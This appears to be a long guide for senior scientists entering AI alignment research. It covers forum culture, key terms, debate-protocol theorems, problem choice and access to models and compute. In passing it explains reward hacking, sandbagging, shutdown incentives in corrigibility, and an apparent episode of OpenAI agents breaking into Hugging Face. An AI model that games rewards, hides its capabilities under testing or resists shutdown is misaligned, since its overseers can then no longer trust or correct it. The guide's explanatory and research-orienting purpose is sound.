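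Forum posts link to the premises they depend on, which a journal article would normally restate. The linked posts may depend on others in turn, and the best objection to one may be in a comment written two years later. Some of the discussion is even harder to find. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), researchers in mechanistic interpretability shared most of their work until mid-2023 on blogs, forums, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Kirchner and colleagues thought the emphasis on speed made the field opaque to young researchers, and established scientists have less time to work it out.

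Academics often judge unfamiliar work partly by who wrote it, which is sometimes impossible on forums because some people post under pseudonyms. In 2020 a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist described the "logit lens", a way of reading out what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation. Researchers now use it widely, and academic papers cite "nostalgebraist, 2020". A reader who dismissed the post because of the name would have missed a useful tool. Later critics objected to the method itself, arguing that it gives an incomplete picture of what causes a model's output.

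The quality of posts varies a great deal. LessWrong also hosts posts on transhumanism and "techno-eugenics", and Transformer reports that the site has endorsed poorly supported claims, such as that AIs will be rational agents. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, wrote on the forum that such claims lead some established academics to think its users greatly overestimate how much they know.

Formal papers have weaknesses too. In a 2026 pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a single coder looked for independent verification of results in ten alignment papers and found none. With so few papers, the true rate could be as high as about 28%, which would still be low.

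A scientist's own training can also mislead them. Economics and psychology professors will each bring assumptions about goals and behaviour that worked well in their own fields, and those assumptions will probably lead them to different mistakes.

### Terms that have relatives elsewhere

Many forum terms describe something that another discipline has studied for decades. Recognising the older idea helps, but it never matches the forum term exactly.

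| Term | Plain meaning | First or defining source | Nearest established idea | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and gather resources | Omohundro (2008); Bostrom (2012) | Economics: people with very different wants all seek money | Most people want other things too, and fear the law; a machine may not |
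| Reward hacking | A system scores well in a way its designers did not want | Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Economics: employees put their effort into whatever the employer measures | An employer can stop paying by results; training works through the score |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that the supervisor cannot fully check | Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Economics: clients rely on experts they cannot judge | A client can ask an independent expert; copies of one model may share the same faults |
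| Corrigibility | A system lets people correct it or switch it off | Soares and colleagues (2015) | Control engineering: manual override | An ordinary machine does not foresee the override and plan around it |
| Inner alignment | The goal a model has learned matches the goal it was trained on | Hubinger and colleagues (2019) | Evolutionary biology: selection favoured having offspring, yet people use contraception | Evolution intended nothing; developers have intentions and can start training again |
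| Eliciting latent knowledge | Getting a model to report what it "knows" even where nobody can check | Christiano and colleagues (2021) | Statistics: scoring rules that reward honest forecasts | Scoring rules need an outcome that somebody eventually observes |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out how a network's internal parts produce its output | Olah and colleagues (2020) | Neuroscience: recording from brain cells and studying damage | Researchers can read and alter every part of a network, and repeat the experiment exactly |

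Reward hacking may be the alignment problem most familiar to economists. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only part of a job, strong bonuses for that part draw effort away from the rest, so the best contract may be a flat salary. A developer has no real equivalent of a flat salary. Training for less time resembles a weaker bonus, but a model that gets no reward signal doesn't learn the task.

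Corrigibility is harder than it looks to an engineer. Soares and colleagues considered a machine that maximises a numerical score and has an off switch. If being switched off gives a lower score than continuing, the machine will resist. If it gives a higher score, the machine has an incentive to get itself switched off. They therefore examined a correction that makes the two scores equal, so that the machine has no incentive to prevent or cause its shutdown. But such a machine also has no incentive to keep the switch working, or to make sure that other machines it builds will obey the switch. They presented the problem as open.

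### One term from first use to peer review

"Mechanistic interpretability" is a good term to trace because Saphra and Wiegreffe have documented its history. Olah coined it, and it first appeared publicly in March 2020 in a series of online articles by OpenAI researchers. They wanted to explain how an image-recognition network works in terms of its individual connections. At the time, most interpretability research on images highlighted the pixels that had influenced a decision. Many researchers had come to doubt that method, and Olah wanted a name that set his approach apart from it.

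Several of those researchers moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. In 2021 Nelson Elhage, Olah and colleagues first explicitly defined the term, comparing their work to reconstructing readable source code from a finished program. The following year Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a model that work together to continue a pattern. Given "ABABA", they find an earlier "A" and predict the "B" that followed it.

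The meaning of "mechanistic" then began to change. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the area, distinguished mechanistic work partly by its "culture" and "research taste". Activation patching copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another to see how the output changes. Nanda counted this technique as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with it.

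By 2023 the work was appearing at academic conferences, and in 2024 Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves published a review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, in the peer-reviewed journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research. That same year, Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The narrowest covers only research that identifies causes inside a network, and the broadest covers all interpretability research. Interpretability has since become the largest topic among safety papers at the main conferences, and a scientist who meets the term in a 2026 abstract still has to check the methods section to see which meaning applies.

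### The complaint about rediscovery

Specialists in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models since at least 2016. They held a popular workshop on this from 2018, and their main conference gave it a section in 2020. When mechanistic interpretability researchers moved from images to language, many of them didn't know this work existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both published in the older field, note that the reading lists in popular guides for newcomers started with papers from 2021 or 2022. Nanda's guide traced activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had used it in 2020. Yonatan Belinkov, who co-founded the workshop, complained that one prominent paper ignored about five years of relevant research.

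Probes are small programs that test whether a network's internal state contains a given piece of information. Specialists learned that, without proper comparisons, many probes seemed to find more information in random numbers than in a trained network. Newcomers who reinvent the probe without reading about this can repeat the mistake, as well as fail to credit earlier work.

According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the area, mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Saphra and Wiegreffe concede part of this, since the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of single components. But each side was publishing where the other didn't look, and Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many language specialists didn't know a community was growing on the forums.

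The same thing could easily happen with psychology or economics, whose literatures are much further from machine learning. Summerfield and colleagues make a complaint of this kind when they compare scheming research with the ape-language studies. Outside researchers can make the reverse mistake. A senior economist who proposes performance contracts for AI systems may find that forum writers discussed and rejected the idea years ago in a comment thread that no academic database covers.

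### What can be said for forums

Researchers can publish faster on forums than at conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Forum posts are also free to read, and criticism of them is public, whereas journals usually keep referees' reports private.

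*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued for more peer-reviewed papers because writing them forces people to solve concrete problems. One commenter replied that academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but that the world needs an answer in ten. Another argued that companies had made most of the progress in mechanistic interpretability and that only some research suits universities. The original poster agreed that each project should go wherever it fits best, but noted that university researchers had invented two widely used methods for explaining a model's decisions.

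The argument from speed works best for tests of particular models, which companies may replace within months. It is weaker for concepts. People still use the 2019 definition of inner alignment, so a few months' delay for review would have done little harm. Open criticism also depends on who is reading. The language specialists could have told forum writers about earlier work on probes, but few of them were reading the forums.

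### A reading order for a senior scientist

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a sensible place to start. Its senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu, and it covers misuse, malfunctions and effects on society, so it shows where alignment sits among other concerns. Readers could then turn to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write. Its short section for policymakers explains jargon such as "sandbagging", which is when a model understates its harmful capabilities because it can tell it is being tested. The parts on loss of control and on control are closest to alignment.

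After these, it makes sense to read one critical paper close to one's own field. Summerfield and colleagues' *Lessons from a Chimp* suits psychologists and biologists, Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper suits linguists and neuroscientists, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's suits philosophers and social scientists. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Risks from Learned Optimization* come next. They are older, but later writers assume readers know their vocabulary.

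The forums are worth opening only after that, preferably with one term or question in mind. It helps to read the post that introduced the term, then its comments, and then newer posts that link to it, since the author may have changed their mind. Conference papers can come last. The LessWrong count of safety papers has a searchable website that lists all 2,328 by topic, with the classifier's reason for each choice.

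This order leaves out most theoretical work on idealised agents, which rarely reaches conferences, and research that companies keep private. It also gives little space to people who think the whole approach will fail, because reports with many contributors tend to settle on what most of them can accept. Readers mainly interested in present harms will also need to look for the AI ethics literature separately. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, so the references in one field will seldom lead to the other.

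The two reports will also become outdated quickly. The first came out in February 2026 and the second came from a meeting in May, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A newcomer who wants to learn about that episode has to read what OpenAI and METR published on their websites.

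## Finding a problem that outside expertise can solve

A scientist who takes the risk seriously and can follow the literature still needs a problem to work on. In their home field, they know from long practice which questions are worth a year's effort. In alignment, they face questions such as how to make sure an AI shares human values, and nobody can tell them what would count as an answer.

An outside expert needs a well-posed problem, one that meets four conditions. Someone who knows nothing about alignment can understand it. A proof or an experimental result can show whether the researcher has solved it, without an insider's judgment. Methods from the researcher's own field have a fair chance of working. Finally, people in alignment would do something differently if they had the answer. Outsiders will probably find the last condition the hardest to judge. For example, a survey of how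 much people trust chatbots meets the first three conditions, but a team that already assumes people trust chatbots too much has no use for the exact percentage.

### Why alignment offers few such problems

Alignment researchers worry most about AI systems more capable than their overseers. These don't exist yet, so experimenters use substitutes, such as a small model that supervises a larger one. They get a clear result about the substitute and then argue about whether it applies to the more capable systems. Biologists who work with mice have the same difficulty, but they can eventually run a trial in people.

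The concepts are also in dispute. In his blog post *OpenAI!* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. A reader asked him what the computational complexity of alignment was, meaning how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Aaronson replied that most of the difficulty lay in defining what it means to align one agent with another, which he thought would take a whole subfield of computer science to work out.

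Many experiments also require machine-learning skill and access to models. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks physicists and mathematicians overestimate how much preparation they need. He says first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start research on neural networks, and that coding ability matters much more. Researchers in fields such as history are less likely to have either.

### The dispute over tractable work

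Alignment researchers disagree about whether newcomers should look for problems they can solve. Aaronson thinks they should. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), he said that progress in any science takes either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory. Without either, he argued, researchers get no signal when they take a wrong path and risk working on whatever their leaders call important. He thought alignment had lacked both until models such as GPT-3 gave people something to experiment on. His slides for *Reform AI Alignment* (2023) advise people to start wherever they can make progress.

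Ngo gives similar advice about conceptual research, which tries to clarify ideas such as deception or goals by argument alone. He tells newcomers to assume that it is useless until it leads to code or theorems, and that they will have to produce these themselves. He makes an exception for working out how AI might cause a catastrophe, and allows that senior researchers who have gained intuitions from hands-on work may be able to stay at a higher level. An economics professor is senior but lacks those intuitions, so the stricter advice probably applies.

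The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks researchers have ruined the field by choosing problems because they are easy. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which he calls a postmortem, starts from the joke about a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there than in the park where he lost them. Wentworth imagines two newcomers. One spends months on getting a model to report what it "knows" where nobody can check, realises she has made no headway, and leaves for governance work. The other works on debate, produces small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. Once this has happened often enough, most of the people left in the field work on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth also thinks that researchers who glimpse the hard part and see no way to approach it find a reason to go back to something easier.

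*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) says that the important problems tend to be "illegible" and so attract less funding, mentoring and collaboration. It adds that newcomers cannot look these problems up, because "There's no list." Its author, a LessWrong user called tsvibt, has spent about a decade on the subject. In the comments, tsvibt compares most current alignment research to sketching the moon with the naked eye when the task is to travel there.

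LessWrong users disagreed about Wentworth's post when they reviewed the best posts of 2024. One reviewer said much of what he criticises is correct prioritisation, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Another found his account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could also do great work by following their curiosity.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether results from today's systems will hold for much more capable ones. If they do, solving easy problems will contribute to solving the main one, but if more capable systems differ in kind, many careful studies of current models could make no progress on it. Nobody can settle this yet. Wentworth says his post assumes the streetlight claim, so it explains how researchers drift toward easy problems better than it shows which problems are important. Established scientists from other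 fields could easily drift the same way, since their students and grant reports depend on steady results.

The pessimists are keener on some outsiders than the optimists are. Wentworth thinks the hard problems require roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, and reports that physicists who understand those problems tend to see ways to start on them immediately. He would like these physicists to form a community mostly separate from the current field. But neither he nor tsvibt can give them a well-posed problem, as tsvibt acknowledges. A tenured physicist who enjoys undefined questions might accept that. Most other people would do better to start with a question they can make progress on, and keep asking how it bears on the harder ones.

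### From a vague question to a theorem

One of the vague questions, whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system, became a mathematical problem in 2018 and has since led to a series of theorems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set the rules for debate between two AI systems. Both receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which debater said the most true and useful things, and the game is zero-sum. The debaters may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either of them to lie. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that could be true in some settings and false in others.

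The formal version replaces the human with a program that makes no mistakes but must finish in "polynomial time", meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single adviser presents a solution, this judge can settle the problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find, as with sudoku. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

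The proof follows the structure of the game. With one adviser, the answer to a question *q* is yes if there is a statement *x* such that the judge *H* accepts (*q*, *x*). With two debaters, it is yes if there is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H* accepts (*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the questions the game can decide are exactly those in PSPACE.

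Counting primes shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some hundred-digit number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue. After about 330 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

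The theorem assumes that the judge never errs and that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only". Their one experiment used handwritten digits. The judge, a program, identified a digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. It was right 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance.

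### How the theorem ran into trouble

In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on experiments in which people played the debaters and the judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Prime numbers illustrate this as well. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Bob can use a quick test to show that she is wrong. Alice then divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can say which without finding a factor, and a widely used form of encryption relies on that being impractical. The 2018 theorem is still correct because it assumes Bob has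 unlimited computing power, which no real debater will have.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, presents a method that works with debaters of limited computing power but requires them to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this form can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when a version that another AI could check is short.

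*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice picks a claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. Then the two repeat the process on that claim. In the last round, a human checks Bob's estimate directly. Alice earns points for correctly saying which way Bob's estimates are wrong, and for giving an opening answer that agrees with his first estimate.

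Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten and cannot find it herself. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice most likely picks a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats the trick on that claim, the error shrinks to about one point, so obfuscation gains her very little.

The main theorem depends on stability. An argument has stability *ρ* if, when each supporting claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so *ρ* = 4. In a proof with a hundred steps that must all be correct, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step can make it certain that at least one step is wrong.

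If an honest Alice can break her argument into claims that she can answer, and the argument is stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) after *d* levels of splitting, whatever Bob does. If she answers correctly only a fraction *p* of the time, some Bob can limit her expected payoff to about *p*/*ρ*^(*d*+1), using not much more computing power than she has. That limit applies even when her arguments are unstable, so instability can stop an honest Alice from establishing a correct answer but doesn't help a dishonest one.

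The first version of this theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three theoretical computer scientists, Lijie Chen at Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun at the University of Texas at Austin, found the mistake, fixed it and became co-authors. Because the problem was well-posed, they could do this without having a view on whether AI threatens human survival.

### What a theorist and a psychologist can take up

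The revised paper of July 2026 leaves several questions open for complexity theorists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know whether stability is necessary, which kinds of problem have stable arguments, or the minimum computing power Bob needs. They suggest that debaters could settle mathematical steps with computer-checked proofs and use the new protocol for evidence from messier sciences. The literature on these questions is short. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a later theoretical paper, has seven references, four to earlier work on debate and three to results in complexity theory from 1977, 1991 and 2002.

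An experimental psychologist can study the judge, whom the theorems treat as a reliable source of answers. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already likes its conclusion. They proposed choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias. They also asked whether majority votes or different instructions would help, and noted conflicting findings on whether time pressure makes belief bias worse. Psychologists know how to run these experiments, and theorists could learn from the results which human errors a protocol must withstand.

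Some of this work requires no AI. In one game from the 2018 paper, two debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. They argue in ordinary language, one of them has to lie, and each may reveal a single pixel. The debaters stand in for a more capable AI because they know more than the judge. Irving and colleagues played the game informally, found it extremely difficult to lie, and left a proper experiment to others. Most later experiments have used language models as both judges and debaters, so a psychologist who recruited human judges would add scarce evidence. Filan (2021), a podcast interview with Barnes about how people behaved in her debates, is a useful starting point.

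The formal version leaves out much of what makes the original question hard. The 2025 proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the method that constructs him needs the correct answers in advance, so nobody can run it. Ordinary training might not find him. The computation needed to run him grows more than eightfold with each additional claim that Alice makes at one level, which limits her to a handful. The result holds on average, so some individual verdicts will be wrong. It also assumes that human judgement is right where it matters, which is doubtful for moral questions. A system that answers honestly in debates could still behave badly when it acts on its own. Irving and colleagues expected debate to need other safety methods alongside it.

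Some alignment researchers admired the 2025 theorem but thought it shouldn't change many minds about whether obfuscation is a problem, and they wanted experiments instead. An outside theorist can get the same response even after completely solving a well-posed problem.

### Aaronson's search at OpenAI

Aaronson had known about the alignment community since about 2006 and kept his distance. He used to ask what its members wanted him to do about the danger, even if they were right about it. When readers of his blog asked what would persuade him to work on alignment, he said that, more than money, he needed "an actual potentially-answerable technical question", even a small one, on which he had an unusual angle. He added that he had a terrible record of working on topics just because he felt he should. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and wrote to ask if he was serious.

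Scott Aaronson took leave from UT Austin, worked mostly from home in Texas, and kept 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre and his students. He arrived without a project, but after a week of talking to safety researchers he had three candidates. The first was a theory of how to learn in environments where a wrong move could kill the learner. The second was what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output, and how hard such explanations are to find. The third was how weaker agents could check stronger ones, which might have led him to work on debate as an alignment method.

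The candidate problem about learning in dangerous environments drew a useful response almost at once. A commenter called Vanessa replied that the best behaviour in such environments is hard even to approximate, in a precise sense, while an efficient method exists for safe ones. She had been thinking about the question for a while without finding an answer she liked. This is a good sign for a candidate problem, because a stranger could say exactly what was known and what was not.

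Aaronson was surprised to find that safety researchers were more enthusiastic about complexity theory than he was. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate paper, had been Aaronson's undergraduate student at MIT and had spent years translating alignment questions into the language of complexity theory. Few psychologists or biologists will have a former student who has done the same for their field.

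His one-year leave became two years, according to *Openness on OpenAI*, and he expects to remain mainly an academic. His 2023 slides also list watermarking, which marks AI-written text so that people can identify it later. Watermarking addresses misuse rather than alignment. Wentworth could fairly cite it as an example of researchers being drawn to questions they can answer.

### Where to find ready problems

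In 2025 and 2026, outside researchers could get questions from funders' calls, from lists of open problems, or from a collaborator inside the field.

A call for proposals shows that somebody wants an answer. But UK AISI's Alignment Project turned down most applicants in its first round, so applying is a slow way to find out whether a question is any good. UK AISI also publishes its own research, including the prover-estimator paper, which Irving worked on there. Reading a few of these papers gives an applicant a much better idea than the call does of what UK AISI's researchers consider a good question.

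The most useful lists of open problems tend to be at the end of technical papers, where researchers say exactly what they could not solve. General lists are less useful. The Singapore Consensus, for example, sets out priorities for the whole of AI safety, and a researcher would still have to turn a priority such as better oversight into a research question. Specialised lists go out of date quickly. Neel Nanda published 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability in 2022, and a newcomer would have to check which of them people have since solved or abandoned. Ngo lists about two dozen governance topics that lack a world expert, such as the vulnerability of nuclear command systems to AI. These belong to AI safety more than to alignment, but they suit historians, lawyers and political scientists.

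A collaborator in alignment is the best judge of whether others in the field would use a result. After leaving OpenAI, Aaronson got a grant from Coefficient Giving to build a research group at Austin. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he describes the group partly as a "consulting shop" to which anyone in alignment can bring theoretical problems. The grant also pays Li, one of the three theorists who corrected the debate theorem. A psychology department could offer the same service for experiments with human judges.

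Collaborators are also few and busy, and an outsider may absorb their view of what matters without noticing. tsvibt warns newcomers that they defer to others on more questions than they realise. For most outside researchers, a good approach is to take a problem from a recent paper, make a little progress on it alone, and then write to the authors. They can answer a specific correction or a small result more easily than an offer of help.

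### Testing a candidate problem in a month

A month is enough to tell whether most candidate problems are worth a year of work. The plan below assumes roughly one or two days a week.

1. In the first week, write the question in one paragraph without any alignment vocabulary, and say what result would count as a "no". Give it to a colleague in the home field and ask them to explain it back. If they can't, the problem probably still depends on a concept that nobody has defined.
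2. In the same week, search for earlier work on the forums and in the home field's own journals.
3. In the second week, try the smallest version. A theorist can work out a case with two claims and one round. A psychologist can play the cat-and-dog game with six colleagues. The aim is to see whether familiar methods get any grip.
4. In the third week, send one page to two alignment researchers who disagree with each other, and ask each what they would do differently if the answer were yes, and if it were no. "Interesting" is not an answer. Silence doesn't prove much either, since busy people ignore good questions too.
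5. In the fourth week, try to break the idea. Suppose the system is much more capable than the people who check it and has a reason to mislead them, and see which step fails first. tsvibt recommends doing this repeatedly with complete proposals for safe AI, including other people's, before trying to improve any single part.
6. At the end, continue if the small version taught you something and at least one insider named a decision that the answer would affect. Otherwise, keep the notes and try another candidate.

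The kinds of problems tsvibt cares about would fail this test, usually in the first week. The test measures whether an outsider can start work now, so a problem that fails it may still be important.

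## Getting access to models and computing power

Some alignment research requires no AI model. The theorists who corrected the debate theorem didn't need one, and a psychologist can play the cat-and-dog game with a photograph and a few colleagues. Research on an actual model depends on how much access the researcher has to it. Almost anyone can pay to query a model, but very few people outside the companies that build the most capable models can examine their internals.

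### Four levels of access

Researchers can pay to query a company's model by having a program send text to the company's computers and receive the model's reply. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Queries show how a model behaves but not why. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US workshop, notes that the models themselves remain unavailable, which limits the research that queries can support. Companies also retire old models, so another laboratory may be unable to repeat an experiment two years later.

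Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. The training happens on the company's computers, and the company keeps the resulting model. A researcher can use fine-tuning to give a model a known flaw and then see whether somebody else's test finds it.

Open-weight models give researchers more access, because anyone can download their parameters, or "weights", and then read and change every part of the model. Probes and activation patching both require this access. The company that released the model can't withdraw downloaded copies, so other laboratories can check the work on exactly the same model.

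The internals of a frontier model are the hardest to reach, because companies mostly limit access to their own staff. An outside researcher usually needs a job at the company or a joint project with someone who works there.

| Access | Alignment questions it suits | Cost in 2026 | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid queries | Does a model behave differently when it seems to be unobserved? Can people catch its mistakes? | About $1,100 for 20,000 long answers, at the prices assumed in the budget below | The company, to almost anyone with an account |
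| Fine-tuning through a company | Can a test detect a flaw that a researcher has trained into a model? | A charge for the training text, then for each query | The company, for models it selects |
| Open weights | Which internal parts cause a behaviour? Does the internal state reveal more than the answers do? | Free to download; roughly $2 to $3 an hour for each rented chip | Nobody, though a licence may set conditions |
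| Frontier internals | Do interpretability methods still work on the most capable systems? | No public price | The company, mostly to its own staff |

### How much computing power academics have

Running an open-weight model takes GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) asked researchers in universities and industry how many they could use. Of the 229 who answered, 62% had fewer than eight, while 15 people had about 86% of all the GPUs reported.

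For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics, most of them doctoral students, at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Some waited two or three days for a turn on their university's machines. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no shared machines, only four GPUs in a desktop computer.

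Four GPUs are enough for a good deal of alignment research. Most respondents used theirs to run models, fine-tune them or train small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated that training Pythia-1B, a small language model, from scratch on four good GPUs would take 41 days with ordinary settings and 18 with better ones. Few outside researchers would need to do this, since they can download the finished model.

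*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models, all accepted by leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. Most of the papers came from universities, and researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others.

These figures probably understate how much computing power research needs. Few papers state how many GPUs the work used. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's account, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments they left out of the paper. Accepted papers also exclude projects that researchers abandoned for lack of computing power.

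All three studies covered people who already work on AI. A psychology department may have no suitable GPUs, while some physicists and biologists have used supercomputers for years and will face a much lower barrier.

### Public computing schemes

The main public scheme for AI in the United States is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on computers run by the government, universities and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has run it as a pilot since 2024 with more than 25 private partners. According to Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), it has supported about 900 research teams and educators.

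NAIRR is slowly becoming more permanent. In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up an operations centre, according to Bruch (2026). MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill this year to establish NAIRR in law.

A beginner may do better with ACCESS, an older NSF programme that gives researchers in all sciences time on national computers. It approves small requests quickly, and Allen and Taufer describe them as suited to a first project. But the award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027. About 71% of the users of these computers between 2014 and 2023 came from the universities with the most research activity, so the scheme has mostly helped places that were already well equipped.

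Britain's counterpart, the AI Research Resource, offers time on supercomputers including Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The European Union and its partner countries share machines through EuroHPC, which takes applications from researchers. Both schemes work partly through calls with deadlines. One British pilot offering online computing had closed to applicants by September 2026.

Applicants who are new to AI should say what they will run, on how many GPUs and for how long. They can get these numbers from a small test on a borrowed machine, and reviewers can then use them to check whether the request makes sense.

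### Company programmes and the university's own permission

AI companies give some researchers free or discounted access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes open to academics in September 2026, six of them run by OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies mainly offer credits, which pay for queries sent by software, and seats, which are accounts that people use by typing. An experiment with thousands of queries needs credits. Seats, such as the 10,000 free or discounted ones that Anthropic announced for scientists in August, are more useful for reading papers or writing code.

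OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program are the natural places to start because both offer credits. OpenAI's credits last a year, and Anthropic's public terms don't give a duration. Six of the ten programmes in the study give no duration, which makes it hard to plan a project that may run for two years. Half of the ten accept only certain types of institution.

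Lavinda, a chemist, found only three extra requirements hidden in the terms of the ten programmes, fewer than she had expected. Her main obstacle was her own university, which required a review of even free AI tools. She had won a workspace with 25 seats for her research group and asked for permission to use it with public scientific data. She got an automatic ticket, but nobody had replied 18 days later, or by the time she published.

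Her experience is a single case, and universities with an existing contract for AI tools may answer within hours. But the delay would affect an outside researcher more than a computer scientist whose department has already been through the process. It makes sense to ask the university's IT office before applying to a company, since the year may start when the company makes the award.

### Testing without permission

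Some alignment experiments involve trying to make a model misbehave. Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and automatic filters may not distinguish research from misuse. The most likely penalty is a suspended account, which could end a study halfway through.

The legal risk is harder to judge. American law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, but in 2021 the Supreme Court read part of that law narrowly, so breaking a website's terms alone is less likely to be a crime. A company could still sue for breach of contract, and other countries have their own laws. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to adopt a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith.

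Researchers can reduce the risk of account suspension by describing the planned tests to the company and getting its agreement in writing. They can also run the tests on an open-weight model on their own computers, which doesn't require an account, though they still have to follow the model's licence.

### Whether work without frontier access is irrelevant

Many researchers feel they must join a company to do work that matters. David Krueger told Transformer that some consider their own projects less important when they lack access to the companies' models. Access also varies inside companies, according to the same article, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

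How much an outsider misses by using open-weight models depends partly on how far those models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026, using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly ahead of that day's best open-weight model. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations from resampled test results. This is a generous standard, and the gap grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher outright.

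The gap between open and closed models may be even larger. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and that companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, and UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rated GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from June, about level overall with a closed model from the previous December.

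A laboratory with four GPUs faces a longer delay, because the best open-weight models are usually too large to run on them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched the frontier within a year or less. Paying another company to host a large open-weight model avoids some of this delay, but the researcher loses much of the access to the model's internals, and some hosts may run a degraded version.

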